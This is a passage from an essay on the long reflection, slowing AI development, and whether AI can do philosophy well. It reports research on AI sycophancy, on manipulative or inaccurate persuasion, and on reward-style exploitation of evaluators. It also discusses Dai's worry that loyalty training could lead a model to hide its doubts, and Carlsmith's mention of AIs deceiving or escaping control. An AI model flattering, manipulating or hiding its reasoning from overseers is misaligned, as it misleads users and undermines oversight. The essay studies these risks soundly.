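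Some reforms favour good aims over bad ones while staying neutral between parties, because they make decisions easier to check. A secret forecast mainly helps the government that has it. But if a government has to publish its forecasts before it adopts a major policy, and independent scorers later compare them with what happened, voters and opponents can use the results too. A government that wants to mislead the public would gain little from this rule and might lose a lot. The rule wouldn't suit military secrets and can't settle whether a policy's aim is right, but people with very different values could support it.

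Governments in office would have good reason to refuse, since the first scores would embarrass them. 80,000 Hours observes that institutions seldom adopt practices with immediate downsides and only distant benefits. One way around this is to pass the rule now and have it take effect after the next election. Neither party would know which of them would then be in power, so each would have to weigh the embarrassment of publishing its own mistakes against the advantage of seeing its rival's.

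## Slowing technology to leave time for reflection

Governments take years to adopt better ways of making decisions, while engineers keep developing technology. People could also close the wisdom gap by holding back dangerous technology while understanding catches up. Supporters disagree widely about how much time this would take. Some philosophers have suggested thousands of years of moral reflection, while Amodei asked in September 2026 for "an extra year or two".

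### The long reflection

Toby Ord and William MacAskill call the longest version the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity, already safe from catastrophe, works out its values before taking irreversible steps. Ord makes it the second of three stages. In the first, humanity reduces existential risk to a low level and makes sure it stays low. In the third, it acts on its conclusions, for example by settling other galaxies or redesigning human biology.

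MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), a forum post, reprints two 2018 interviews in which MacAskill gives his reasons for a long reflection. Aristotle was brilliant and cared deeply about morality, yet he thought slavery was justified. MacAskill thinks people today are probably making mistakes just as bad, and would spread them across the universe if they expanded now. He imagines ten billion people spending 10,000 years, or perhaps a million, debating what is valuable, and compares this to thinking before choosing a career. If humanity lasts a billion years, spending 10,000 of them this way is like spending seven hours of an eighty-year life.

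The people reflecting would have to decide what is ultimately valuable, and therefore what to do with the universe. MacAskill hopes they would agree, but he also considers compromises. One part of civilization might pursue art and ordinary human flourishing while another pursued pure bliss. Or everyone could receive an equal share of the universe, which he put at about a thousand galaxies, and then trade. (Ord has since estimated that people could reach only about 20 billion galaxies, or two each.) MacAskill worries that if there is a correct answer about what is valuable, many owners might miss it.

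Waiting would barely reduce what humanity could eventually reach. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach every year, but in *The Precipice* Ord puts the loss at about one part in five billion annually. At that rate, ten thousand years of reflection would lose 0.0002 per cent of what humanity could reach, and a million years 0.02 per cent. These figures leave out people who are alive now. Even a twenty-year delay would be a great loss to someone who mainly wants AI to cure their parents' diseases.

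Writers have also disagreed about whether the reflection should come before or after superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. Ord addressed this in a discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), an essay by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI safety. Ord meant the reflection to come before, and believes MacAskill did too. In an ideally managed world, he says, people would instead develop narrower and safer tools, comparable to Wikipedia or theorem-proving programs. But in one of the 2018 interviews, MacAskill discussed a world in which obedient AI systems already run the economy. He thought it would be reckless to tell them to work out what is right and then do it, and preferred that they offer arguments while people made the judgements, at least at first.

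### Viatopia

In January 2026, MacAskill proposed a more general goal in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* He calls it viatopia, a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares aiming for it to lost travellers climbing to higher ground to see more when they don't yet know where to go.

By his exact definition, a viatopia has an expected value at least half the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, which is one so good that only one possible future in 10,000 would be better. Suppose such an outcome is worth 100. A society with a 60 per cent chance of reaching it and a 40 per cent chance of a future worth nothing has an expected value of 60, so it qualifies. If the bad future is instead full of suffering and worth −50, the expected value falls to 40 and the society doesn't qualify, even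 though its chance of success is the same.

MacAskill suggests aiming for viatopia, a set of conditions that would help almost any future go well, such as material abundance, a low risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, and debates in which better arguments tend to win. He contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians design an ideal society and aim for it, but later generations usually find their designs appalling. Others solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives them no way to choose between, say, speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain wisdom.

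The long reflection is one possible viatopia. MacAskill no longer assumes that it must last long, because superintelligent AI could do a vast amount of thinking in little calendar time. This makes the idea more practical, but relying on such AI means that people would build the most dangerous technology before they reflected. His list of useful conditions includes both technological capability and wisdom, so it doesn't settle which should come first.

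### An authority strong enough to stop change

The economist Robin Hanson attacked the long reflection in 2021, arguing that many small choices, each harmless, add up within decades to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Cities, for example, were built around the car through many separate decisions, and few could now do without it. Preventing all such change for centuries would take far more control than preventing nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thought only a world government could do it.

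Ord and MacAskill want to delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until people know that the risk is low or can't be avoided. They never proposed banning all new technology until the reflection ends, and Ord calls that reading a straw man. He would also prefer only as many binding international rules as are needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone.

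His reply answers the objection as Hanson stated it, but the narrower ban could become harder to enforce over time. Training the most powerful AI systems now takes huge data centres, which inspectors can find. If ordinary computers could eventually do the same work, inspectors would have to watch everyone who owned one, so a ban lasting two thousand years might need far more surveillance than one lasting twenty.

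A longer period of reflection also requires a lower risk each year. If each year brings a one in 10,000 chance that something goes permanently wrong, humanity has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 years. For a 99 per cent chance, it would have to reduce the yearly risk to about one in a million.

### Who would decide when to stop

Hanson also fears that the regime would never end. People who grew up in a static world of moral debate might think it ideal, and if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could block the decision forever. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he adds that any power strong enough to protect reflection and limit competition between countries could lock in its own values, which is the outcome the long reflection was meant to prevent.

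MacAskill accepts part of this. In a passage Hanson quotes, MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to make some institutions permanent to stop anyone from making a whole set of values permanent. He even suggests international rules to keep any one country from becoming too populous.

As a safeguard, a ban could lapse every ten years unless countries renewed it, so that a minority could not keep it going by blocking a vote. But a ban that people could end so easily would probably not allow a long reflection. If the chance of renewal were 95 per cent each time, the ban would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting a century and only a 0.6 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

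A related objection is that the order of the stages is circular. Felix Stocker argued in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020) that humanity can't eliminate existential risk without making momentous, irreversible decisions. The EA Forum entry *Long reflection* explains that these include decisions about world government, space and human enhancement, which people were supposed to reflect on first. Ord concedes that the two-stage order is a simplification, and that people would keep discovering and avoiding traps as they went along. He still thinks they should deal with the current dangers before turning to reflection. That seems right for engineered diseases, where nearly everyone agrees on what counts as safety, but less so for a permanent world authority.

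### Thought without practice

In *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, Larks (2022) argues that holding back growth and competition would make people worse at thinking. A tribe with foolish beliefs about hunting goes hungry, and a company that misunderstands its customers loses money. Without such checks, ideas would spread because they were fun to believe or made their believers look good. Larks also expects people in a stagnant society to fight over fixed shares, as Friedman's history suggests, and to use moral arguments as weapons.

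Larks also mentions Japan, which largely closed itself off from the 1630s to the 1850s and, as far as Larks knows, produced no great advance in that time. The Japanese mathematician Seki Takakazu did work out determinants, a basic tool of algebra, in 1683, slightly before Leibniz did in Europe. But this does little to ease Larks's worry about ethics, because mathematicians can check one another's proofs without trade or war, and moral philosophers have no equivalent way to check their arguments.

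MacAskill wants some practical tests, in which different societies would try different ways of life and migration would help show which ones people preferred. Larks replies that a society might attract migrants by living off its neighbours, and that MacAskill's population limits might force the most attractive countries to turn people away.

Larks concludes that people should reflect while they grow richer and settle space, not beforehand. Larks's objection is strong against a general halt to growth, which Larks admits MacAskill may not have meant. It is much weaker against Ord's version, in which people would keep trading, governing and inventing most things.

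Safety might also change what people value. Lukas Gloor, a researcher who works on reducing suffering, commented on Larks's post that many people become devoted altruists out of desperation about the state of the world. By the time of a long reflection, other people would already have dealt with the worst problems. Clarkson became an abolitionist while British ships were still carrying slaves, and someone who only read about the trade centuries later might never have cared as much. Gloor doesn't say which kind of person would have better values. He adds that people's conclusions could depend on the order in which they heard the arguments, or on arguments that exploited weaknesses in human minds.

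### Correcting people first

Dai thinks the name "long reflection" wrongly implies that people mainly lack time to think. He lists eight flaws that he thinks people must correct before they can safely build superintelligence. For example, he says they have no workable moral theory, are easy to manipulate, do much of what they do for status, and are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy but don't realise it. One of his examples is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder wanted to do as much good as possible and went to prison for fraud. A commenter replied that fraud and bad incentives explain FTX better than philosophical overconfidence does, and that humanity's inability to coordinate is the more urgent flaw.

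Ord agrees with most of Dai's list and regards correction and reflection as parts of the same process, though he isn't sure what it means to say that humans are bad at philosophy. He wants humanity to reach safety first, but Dai thinks people can't be secure until they have largely corrected themselves, because until then they might end the process too early out of overconfidence, or follow a bad idea so far that they could never turn back.

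Both base their hopes on the moral progress of the past few thousand years. Dai calls this progress mysterious, but another commenter thinks technology explains it, since machines made slaves less useful and gave people time to think. If so, stopping technology might also stop the moral progress that both men want to continue.

### Philosophy with a deadline

Bostrom gave nearly the opposite advice in *Superintelligence* (2014), calling it "philosophy with a deadline." He argued that a discovery's value is the benefit of having the information earlier than people otherwise would. If someone proves a theorem in 2030 that AI would have proved in 2040, the proof is worth ten years of use, however profound it is. He therefore suggested that philosophers leave some of the eternal questions to wiser successors and work for now on making it more likely that there will be such successors.

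The advice depends on wise people, or wise machines, being in charge later. In an essay that MichaelA quotes, Gloor criticises a similar argument, that people worried about future suffering should simply help humanity survive and let its descendants settle the ethics. He replies that if careful, open-minded altruists end up in control, they will already have avoided most bad futures. The danger lies in futures where such people are not in control, and leaving ethics to later generations does not help in those cases.

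People have to settle a question early if they will make a decision that depends on it before wiser successors exist, and if they can't reverse that decision. The moral status of AI systems already meets the first condition, because companies create, copy and retire these systems every day, although nobody knows whether the systems can suffer. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he had no clue what a good society would look like if it contained trillions of AI beings as well as people.

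Philosophers can probably leave the full theory of consciousness until later, but someone has to choose rules for AI systems in the meantime. Some mistakes are partly reversible. For example, Anthropic has promised to keep the weights (the numbers that store what a model learned) of its publicly released models so that it could run them again. Past suffering cannot be undone, however, and generosity to AI systems also has dangers. If a country of 100 million voters gave AI systems the vote and a company then ran a billion copies of one, the copies would have 91 per cent of the votes, and people could never take the vote back without their consent. The urgent task is to find rules that would prevent both such suffering and such a loss of political control, whichever theory of consciousness is true.

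The deadline for deciding how to allocate space is later. Ord's figure for the loss of galaxies implies that people could debate for thousands of years and lose only a tiny fraction of them, as long as nobody starts settling in the meantime. Nobody could catch a self-copying probe travelling at nearly the speed of light, so the deadline is the first launch. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim the Moon or other celestial bodies, but it wasn't written with such probes in mind. People need to agree on who may launch one before anybody can build it, but they can leave open what the galaxies are for. Dividing the galaxies up now would itself be a kind of lock-in.

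A harder case is metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is, how philosophical reasoning works and when people can trust it. It matters for AI because people who can't tell good philosophical arguments from bad ones also can't tell whether an AI system is a wiser successor or merely a persuasive one. Dai thinks that defending people against manipulation by AI may require solving metaphilosophy, and that this may take at least several decades. He bases the estimate on related subjects such as metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. Philosophers have worked on metaethics for more than a century and still disagree. That is a good reason to expect metaphilosophy to take a long time, but it can't show how long.

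### What a year or two could buy

The 2026 calls to slow AI asked for much less time. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. The signatories thought society might need the option of slowing down to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. The statement doesn't mention reflection on values. A week later, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposed American rules, and it also concentrated on existential risk.

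According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), Amodei's September essay asked for slower AI development so that companies and governments could address the risks. The article instead favours letting companies develop AI at full speed and testing each system thoroughly before release. That might make products safer, but it could leave the public less time to reflect, because companies' unreleased systems would be further ahead of anything outsiders had seen.

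In a second essay, at the end of November, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He also thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that he asserts this rather than arguing for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to reach an agreement with China.

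Rivalry with China limits how long the United States could slow down alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. It concludes that the United States could probably slow down moderately without losing its lead, since Chinese companies would have less to copy. Even on this hopeful view, the available time is closer to Amodei's year or two than to Dai's decades.

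How much a short delay helps depends on how close the work is to being finished. Suppose very powerful AI would otherwise arrive in three years. A two-year delay would leave enough time to develop good rules for the treatment of AI systems if that takes five years, but if metaphilosophy takes thirty years, the delay would only reduce the shortfall from 27 years to 25.

A two-year delay could be long enough to list irreversible decisions, identify those that supporters of rival moral theories would all reject, and write temporary rules against them. California went from a vetoed AI bill to a new law in twelve months, with an expert report in between, and an Irish-style citizens' assembly takes less than a year. Two years would probably be too short for a treaty like the Montreal Protocol, unless governments moved much faster than they did over the ozone layer. Nor would two years bring philosophers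 to agreement, since most of their views hardly changed between the surveys of 2009 and 2020.

No one seems to have published a plan for using a short delay for reflection. In 2018 MacAskill hoped that others would work out how to organise a long reflection. Ord would rather not organise it formally, since philosophy had no formal structure during the past three thousand years and a bad one could trap people. Dai mainly wants to preserve the conditions in which people have improved so far. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026 and used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). The charity also points out that people could keep using today's AI while companies stopped building anything more powerful, so anyone who wanted to spend the time on philosophy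 could use it to help.

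## Using AI to do philosophy and give wise advice

A delay of a year or two would be worth far more if AI systems could do a century of philosophy in that time. Philosophers don't need laboratories or clinical trials, so AI might speed up their work even more than it speeds up science. But nobody can test a theory of justice the way an engineer tests whether a program runs. Whether AI can raise wisdom as fast as power depends largely on its philosophical competence, meaning how well it reasons about questions whose answers people can't check by observation or proof.

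### Why AI might be worse at philosophy than at engineering

Dai expects AI's philosophical competence to lag behind its technical ability unless people make a special effort to improve it. His argument, which he has developed in several essays, runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers make an AI system good at a task by giving it many good examples, or quick feedback on whether its answers are right.
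2. Mathematics and programming supply both, since a computer can check a proof or run a program.
3. Philosophy supplies neither. Good examples are scarce, and experts disagree about which ones are good.
4. AI will therefore probably become powerful before it becomes good at philosophy.
5. People may not notice, because a system trained to satisfy human judges can learn to give arguments that persuade them, whether or not the arguments are sound.
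6. Some decisions that depend on philosophy are irreversible, and people or AI systems may make them before anyone finds the errors.

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai compared philosophy to hands, which the image generators of the time drew badly, for example by giving a person six fingers in an otherwise convincing landscape. Dai thought drawing hands was not a very hard problem, because anybody can spot a bad hand and developers can always photograph more good ones. He later noted that the generators had become much better. By contrast, philosophers can't produce good arguments on demand, and other people can't recognise them at a glance.

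The history of philosophy is also a poor source of feedback. According to a passage on the blog Leiter Reports (2026), theories keep returning after philosophers have supposedly refuted them. A developer who wanted to train an AI system on correct answers about free will would first have to take a side in the debate.

Dai gave a more theoretical explanation in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). A proof can end an argument in mathematics, but in philosophy every argument may meet a counterargument, which may meet another, and no fixed number of rounds is sure to settle the matter. Dai compares this to a computer that may revise its answer forever. It might reach the right answer and never change it again, but someone watching couldn't tell whether that had happened.

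He also divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing ideas, evaluating them, and changing how one does both in light of past arguments. AI might learn to evaluate ideas by copying human judgements. But it would have few examples of important new ideas to learn from, and the third activity happens in philosophers' heads and leaves little record. A developer could skip the first and third activities and have a system search for whatever idea its learned evaluator scores highest. Dai doubts this would be safe in the long run, because the search might find an argument that exploits a flaw in the evaluator, much as an advertiser might find a slogan that works for bad reasons.

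One remedy Dai proposes is to make progress in metaphilosophy until people understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) lists other ways things could go well. People could solve the important problems themselves and program the answers into AI, AI could learn philosophy from humans or simulated humans, or everyone could agree to stop and reflect. AI systems could also follow their users' instructions and protect those users until enough of them had worked out the answers. Dai thinks each of these is hard to achieve under competitive pressure.

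### Reasons to expect AI to keep up

The most direct objection to Dai is that philosophy may not be special. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) considers the view of Williamson, an Oxford logician, that philosophy is a science like mathematics, with its own methods but no more distinctive than other sciences. He thinks it advances through small contributions by thousands of researchers and doesn't need rare visionaries. If he is right, AI that can automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy too, with many copies working on small problems at once.

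The post still considers Dai more likely to be right. Dai replied there that people have partly formalised mathematics through logic and set theory. They have also partly formalised science through Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction that favours simpler explanations. He knows of nothing similar for philosophy and asks how Williamson would explain the difference.

Williamson's view fits some parts of philosophy better than others. A system that can prove theorems should be able to find more impossibility results like those in population ethics, and to search theories for contradictions. In these tasks, AI might well raise understanding as fast as it raises power. Dai's argument applies to the rest of philosophy, such as deciding which of several principles to give up once a theorem has shown that they conflict.

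People may learn less than they expect from an AI's result, even when they can check it. In a discussion under Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Kenny Easwaran mentioned claims that AI-written mathematical proofs contain fewer reusable ideas than human ones. AI might then use up the open conjectures without adding much to mathematicians' understanding. He wasn't sure this was true, or would stay true for long.

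Another critic expected AI to learn philosophy from the existing literature and human ratings, and thought people wouldn't hand power to systems they knew to be incompetent, just as nobody would employ AI as a mathematician if it were bad at mathematics. Dai answered that he was uncertain enough to see a lot of room for risk. People might use new technology to lock in their religion or ideology as a show of loyalty, or fall for bad arguments from systems built to persuade. A country couldn't recover from these mistakes as it usually can from a bad economic policy.

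A third critic accepted that AI might be worse at philosophy than at technology, but pointed out that humans are too, so AI widens the gap only if its imbalance is larger than ours. The critic thought it might even be smaller, since humans are only just capable of philosophy, which leaves more room for improvement. Dai replied that companies may spend more on technical ability because customers pay for it. This seems the stronger consideration for the next few years, since a system that writes better code is easier to sell than a better theory of personal identity.

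### Loyal systems and honest philosophers

Dai has more recently argued that training AI to be loyal can make it worse at philosophy. Nobody has settled what values are or whether moral claims can be true, so an honest philosopher should be uncertain about both. If moral realism is true, an AI system might be obliged to do what is objectively right even when its developers want something else. A system that takes this possibility seriously can't be completely sure it should follow its developers.

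Training that rewards complete loyalty may therefore punish good reasoning. Dai describes several possible results. The system might adopt antirealism because that is the most convenient view for something that has to obey. It might claim to be uncertain about ethics but never apply that uncertainty to its own values. At worst, it might keep its doubts and learn to hide them.

One possible answer is to use two separate systems. One would do only philosophical research and need no loyalty to anyone's plans, while the other could follow instructions without having views about metaethics. A single system could also keep a commitment without being certain that it is right. A judge who doubts a law may still apply it, because judges who overrule any law they dislike would be dangerous. Anthropic's constitution for Claude similarly asks it to treat moral questions as open but not to undermine human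 oversight, even when an argument for doing so seems convincing.

This reduces the conflict, though a system that must never act on certain conclusions might still learn to avoid reaching them. Researchers could test for this by asking a model the same metaethics questions before and after training it to be loyal. If its answers shifted sharply towards antirealism without any new argument, that would give Dai's concern some support.

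### Carlsmith's reply

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing only for himself, agrees that philosophy matters for AI safety. But he thinks people often exaggerate how much of it they must get right.

He thinks one of the main tasks of philosophy is to extend concepts to unfamiliar cases. People learn what "honest" means from ordinary examples, then have to decide whether the word applies to an unusual one. They try a general principle, compare it with their judgements about cases, and revise both until they fit together, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. AI systems will need to do this constantly, since they will have abilities and information that people lacked when they formed these concepts.

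Carlsmith calls the kind of philosophy he wants "human-like" because there may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept. For example, there may be several consistent ways to extend our present morality to the question of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People may still care that AI uses the one they would endorse after reflection. Teaching AI to do this could be more like raising someone in a culture than like teaching them physics.

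He divides the problem into capability and disposition. A superintelligent system will almost by definition be able to work out how humans would extend their concepts, so he expects the capability to arrive by default, though perhaps later than people need it. The harder part is making sure that the system reasons this way when it acts, since it could understand honesty perfectly well and still deceive people, as a con artist may.

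Carlsmith also thinks that few philosophical errors are irreversible. People make them all the time, about everything from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a fetus is a person, and life goes on. Some do great harm, but they threaten the whole future only if they permanently set humanity on the wrong path. An AI system doesn't need sophisticated philosophy to recognise that the worst things it could do, such as killing people or escaping its developers' control, are wrong. In many other cases, a safe system that was unsure could ask.

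In the comments on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Dai doubts that human judges, who are slow and expensive, can provide enough feedback, or that their judgements would stay reliable once a superhuman system is optimized to score well. He adds that AI might look philosophically competent while missing important parts of what humans do. He also asks whose philosophy it should copy. Traditions disagree so much that a lot of human philosophy must be wrong, and imposing one tradition on everyone seems no more acceptable than reproducing all of them.

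Carlsmith and Dai are closer than this exchange suggests. Carlsmith admits that ethics never gets the kind of feedback that forecasting does, and he expects people to need special care with it. They disagree mainly about how much has to go right early. Carlsmith would first build systems that are merely safe and use them to work on the subtler questions. Dai fears that people will discover these systems are bad at philosophy only after the systems are better than humans at nearly everything else and nobody can stop the transition.

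### When an adviser can predict your answer

Carlsmith makes an exception to this order for manipulation. He thinks it would be a catastrophe if AI systems systematically manipulated people, but philosophers have only a rough idea of where manipulation begins. Brainwashing clearly counts, while an emotional speech may or may not.

Suppose an AI adviser has to tell a patient about an operation that nine in ten people survive. It can predict that 80 per cent of patients like her will agree to the operation if it mentions the survivors first, and 55 per cent if it mentions the deaths first. It has to mention one of them first, so for a quarter of these patients, the order it chooses will determine whether they have the operation.

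A human doctor has the same problem but can't predict the effect as well, and few people would call a doctor manipulative for mentioning the survivors first. An adviser that knows what each wording will do is harder to judge. Choosing the order at random would avoid steering patients in one direction, but would leave a serious decision to chance. The adviser could instead choose the order that leads to whatever the patient would decide after long reflection. That sounds better, but the adviser would then have to judge what counts as good reflection, which is a philosophical question.

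Asking the patient how she wants to hear the facts doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the wording of that question can also affect her answer. Carlsmith adds that a system might be unable to ask, because the situation is too complicated for any human to understand or because there is no time.

The problem is urgent because it affects people working on every other problem, including researchers who use advanced AI to study safety and could be manipulated by it. Carlsmith wants developers to collect examples of people reasoning well about such cases in practice, which he thinks would be more useful than most academic papers. He also wants researchers to record what happens when AI systems reflect on their principles in a contained setting, and to develop tools for examining how a system reached its conclusion.

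### A ladder of judges

*Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest post for Forethought by Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, describes two procedures for getting good philosophy out of AI. Adelstein guesses that there is a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. He notes that humans acquired some philosophical ability as a by-product of general intelligence, even though evolution didn't select for it, whereas developers would be aiming for it more directly.

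In the first procedure, human philosophers assess AI systems, and developers improve the systems until they are somewhat better at philosophy than their judges. These systems then judge the next generation, which judges the one after. The judges are supposed to assess the quality of the reasoning, whether or not they agree with its conclusion.

The ladder depends on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. Many students can see that Parfit was a great philosopher, for instance, although they couldn't have written his books. This also has to hold at every step. If each generation's judgement is right 95 per cent of the time and errors are independent, the chance that ten rounds all go right is about 60 per cent. If each judgement is right 99 per cent of the time, the chance rises to about 90 per cent.

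This calculation assumes that a single mistake can never be corrected, which may be too pessimistic. If each new generation instead has a 50 per cent chance of detecting and correcting an earlier error, the chance that the ladder is on course never falls below about 91 per cent, however many rounds there are. But if each generation learns its standards from the last, it may inherit the mistake and rate it as good philosophy. The ladder's reliability therefore depends more on whether later generations can detect the judges' errors than on how often the judges err.

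One reader of Forethought's newsletter saw no reason to think that recognising good philosophy is easier than doing it. In chess, checking that a move is the best available is about as hard as finding it, because both require considering all the opponent's replies. Philosophical arguments may be similar. In Forethought's interview with Adelstein, the researcher Fin Moorhouse was also sceptical that repeated self-evaluation would work as well as it needs to.

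Adelstein also acknowledges that the ideal Kantian may be just as good a philosopher as the ideal utilitarian, in which case we could never choose between them by judging their skill alone. He suggests running several ladders and trusting the conclusions they converge on. Their agreement would be good evidence only if their errors were independent, and systems trained on much the same human writing could easily make the same errors.

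### Shulman's plan

Adelstein thinks a plan by Carl Shulman may be the most promising. Developers would train many superintelligent systems with different rules of reasoning. Some might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, while others might prefer simple general principles. People would then rank the systems on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would trust the best ones on questions that nobody can check.

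The plan assumes that the rules which work best on checkable questions also work best on questions we can't check. Adelstein says this might be false because success in science may come mostly from finding simple theories that fit the data. In ethics, a system with the wrong starting intuitions might reason perfectly and still reach wrong conclusions.

Several sets of rules might also do equally well on the checkable questions. For example, two systems could forecast equally accurately but disagree about what to do when a theory conflicts with a strong moral intuition. One gives up the theory and so rejects the repugnant conclusion, while the other gives up the intuition and accepts the conclusion. No result in physics or economics would show which system to believe.

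In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues in effect carried out a small version of the plan. They tested language models on problems like Newcomb's, using both questions with agreed answers and questions that divide decision theorists. Models that did better on the agreed questions were more favourable to evidential decision theory, and so to taking one box, unlike most philosophers.

A supporter of Shulman's plan could count this as some evidence against the philosophers. But the models may have learned the preference from internet forums where taking one box is popular, and better models may have absorbed more of their training data. The plan would need systems whose rules of reasoning differed in known ways, so that researchers could tell which rule produced the preference.

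When a newsletter reader raised the point about differences between subjects, Adelstein suggested also testing the systems on philosophical questions whose answers people are already confident about. The reader replied that this would first require a method for deciding which answers people should be confident about. The reader also thought people should directly assess whether a system's rules of reasoning are plausible, as well as count its past successes. These additions would improve the plan, but they require some of the metaphilosophy it was meant to avoid.

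### How good current systems are

Adelstein thinks current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students. This is one person's impression, and there is little systematic evidence. For *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 professional philosophers, who didn't find the models useful and complained that they had no memory, stable beliefs or initiative. Systems have changed so much since then that these complaints apply less to today's models.

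In 2025, Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues released a larger test called MoReBench. It has 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria, based on experts' judgements, for what good reasoning about the scenarios should include or avoid. The criteria cover how a model identifies and weighs the relevant considerations, as well as what it recommends. A model's results on mathematics, programming and science tests did not predict how well it would do on MoReBench.

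This fits Dai's argument and is some evidence against the assumption behind Shulman's plan. But the benchmark measures how closely a model's reasoning matches what experts look for, so a model with a better approach than the experts could lose marks for it.

#### Advice that people prefer

In a 2025 study, Danica Dillion and colleagues had Americans rate advice from GPT-4o and from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, on dilemmas that readers had sent to the column. They rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

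The raters were members of the public, so the study shows that people like AI's moral advice, but not whether the advice is good. Work by Myra Cheng and colleagues, also from 2025, suggests that people can like bad advice. They found that 11 leading models approved of what users had done about 50 per cent more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving someone. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, those who discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. But they rated the flattering answers as better and trusted them more.

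The flattering model made its users less wise by the standards of Grossmann's wise-reasoning tasks, in which people score higher for considering other viewpoints. A company that trained its system on users' ratings would be rewarding it for making them less wise.

#### Answers that depend on wording

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found in 2025 that the models they tested were more biased than people on moral dilemmas. The models were more reluctant to recommend acting over doing nothing, and most also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. For example, a model might answer "no" both when asked whether to report a colleague and when asked whether to keep quiet.

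The researchers also compared versions of a model with and without the extra training that turns it into a chatbot, and concluded that this training had probably caused the biases. This gives some support to Dai's suspicion that training a system to behave well can distort its moral reasoning, although the study wasn't about loyalty or metaethics. The models are now at least two years old, and developers can correct a bias this simple once they know about it, though biases that no one has thought to test for are harder to correct.

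### Persuasion without understanding

Bad philosophical advice is more dangerous if people can't resist it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, reports that AI out-persuaded champion debaters. It also reports that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

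An earlier study by Hackenburg's team, published in 2025, is more worrying for philosophy. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Answers that contained a lot of information persuaded people most, and people evidently couldn't tell how much of that information was false.

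Persuasive AI can also correct people's mistakes. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a model discuss conspiracy theories with people who believed them. The participants' belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker found that almost all of a sample of the model's claims were true, which let the researchers confirm that people had moved towards the truth.

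People have no independent way to check philosophical claims, so they can judge an AI system's arguments only by whether they find them convincing. Suppose the system offers equal numbers of sound and unsound arguments, and someone accepts 40 per cent of the sound ones and 35 per cent of the unsound ones. When an argument convinces them, the chance that it is sound is 0.40 ÷ 0.75, or about 53 per cent, barely higher than the 50 per cent chance for any argument the system offers. If they accepted only 5 per cent of the unsound arguments, the chance would be about 89 per cent. Most of the value of an AI philosopher would therefore depend on the listener's ability to recognise bad arguments, and bad arguments are harder to recognise when the system is more persuasive.

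### Who is working on the problem

Cotton-Barratt's essay competition with AI Impacts offered $25,000 in prizes. Its entries differed mainly over whether people must define wisdom and philosophy before automating them.

*Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* (Ruthenis, AI Impacts) describes philosophical reasoning as the ability to divide a subject into concepts that cover it compactly and completely. On this account, physicists rarely need philosophy now because earlier philosophical work settled which concepts to use. Ruthenis wants researchers to start by formalising the mental procedures people use to find such concepts. Doing so would advance metaphilosophy, but the account fits the founding of new sciences better than it fits ethics, where people who share the same concepts can still disagree about what to do.

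AI Impacts' *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* starts from the observation that existing systems can reliably do language tasks of medium difficulty many thousands of times. For example, a philosopher could use such a system to search 50,000 papers for every argument that relies on a particular premise, then check a sample by hand. This would help philosophers, who can't read most of what other philosophers write, though it wouldn't make the system wise.

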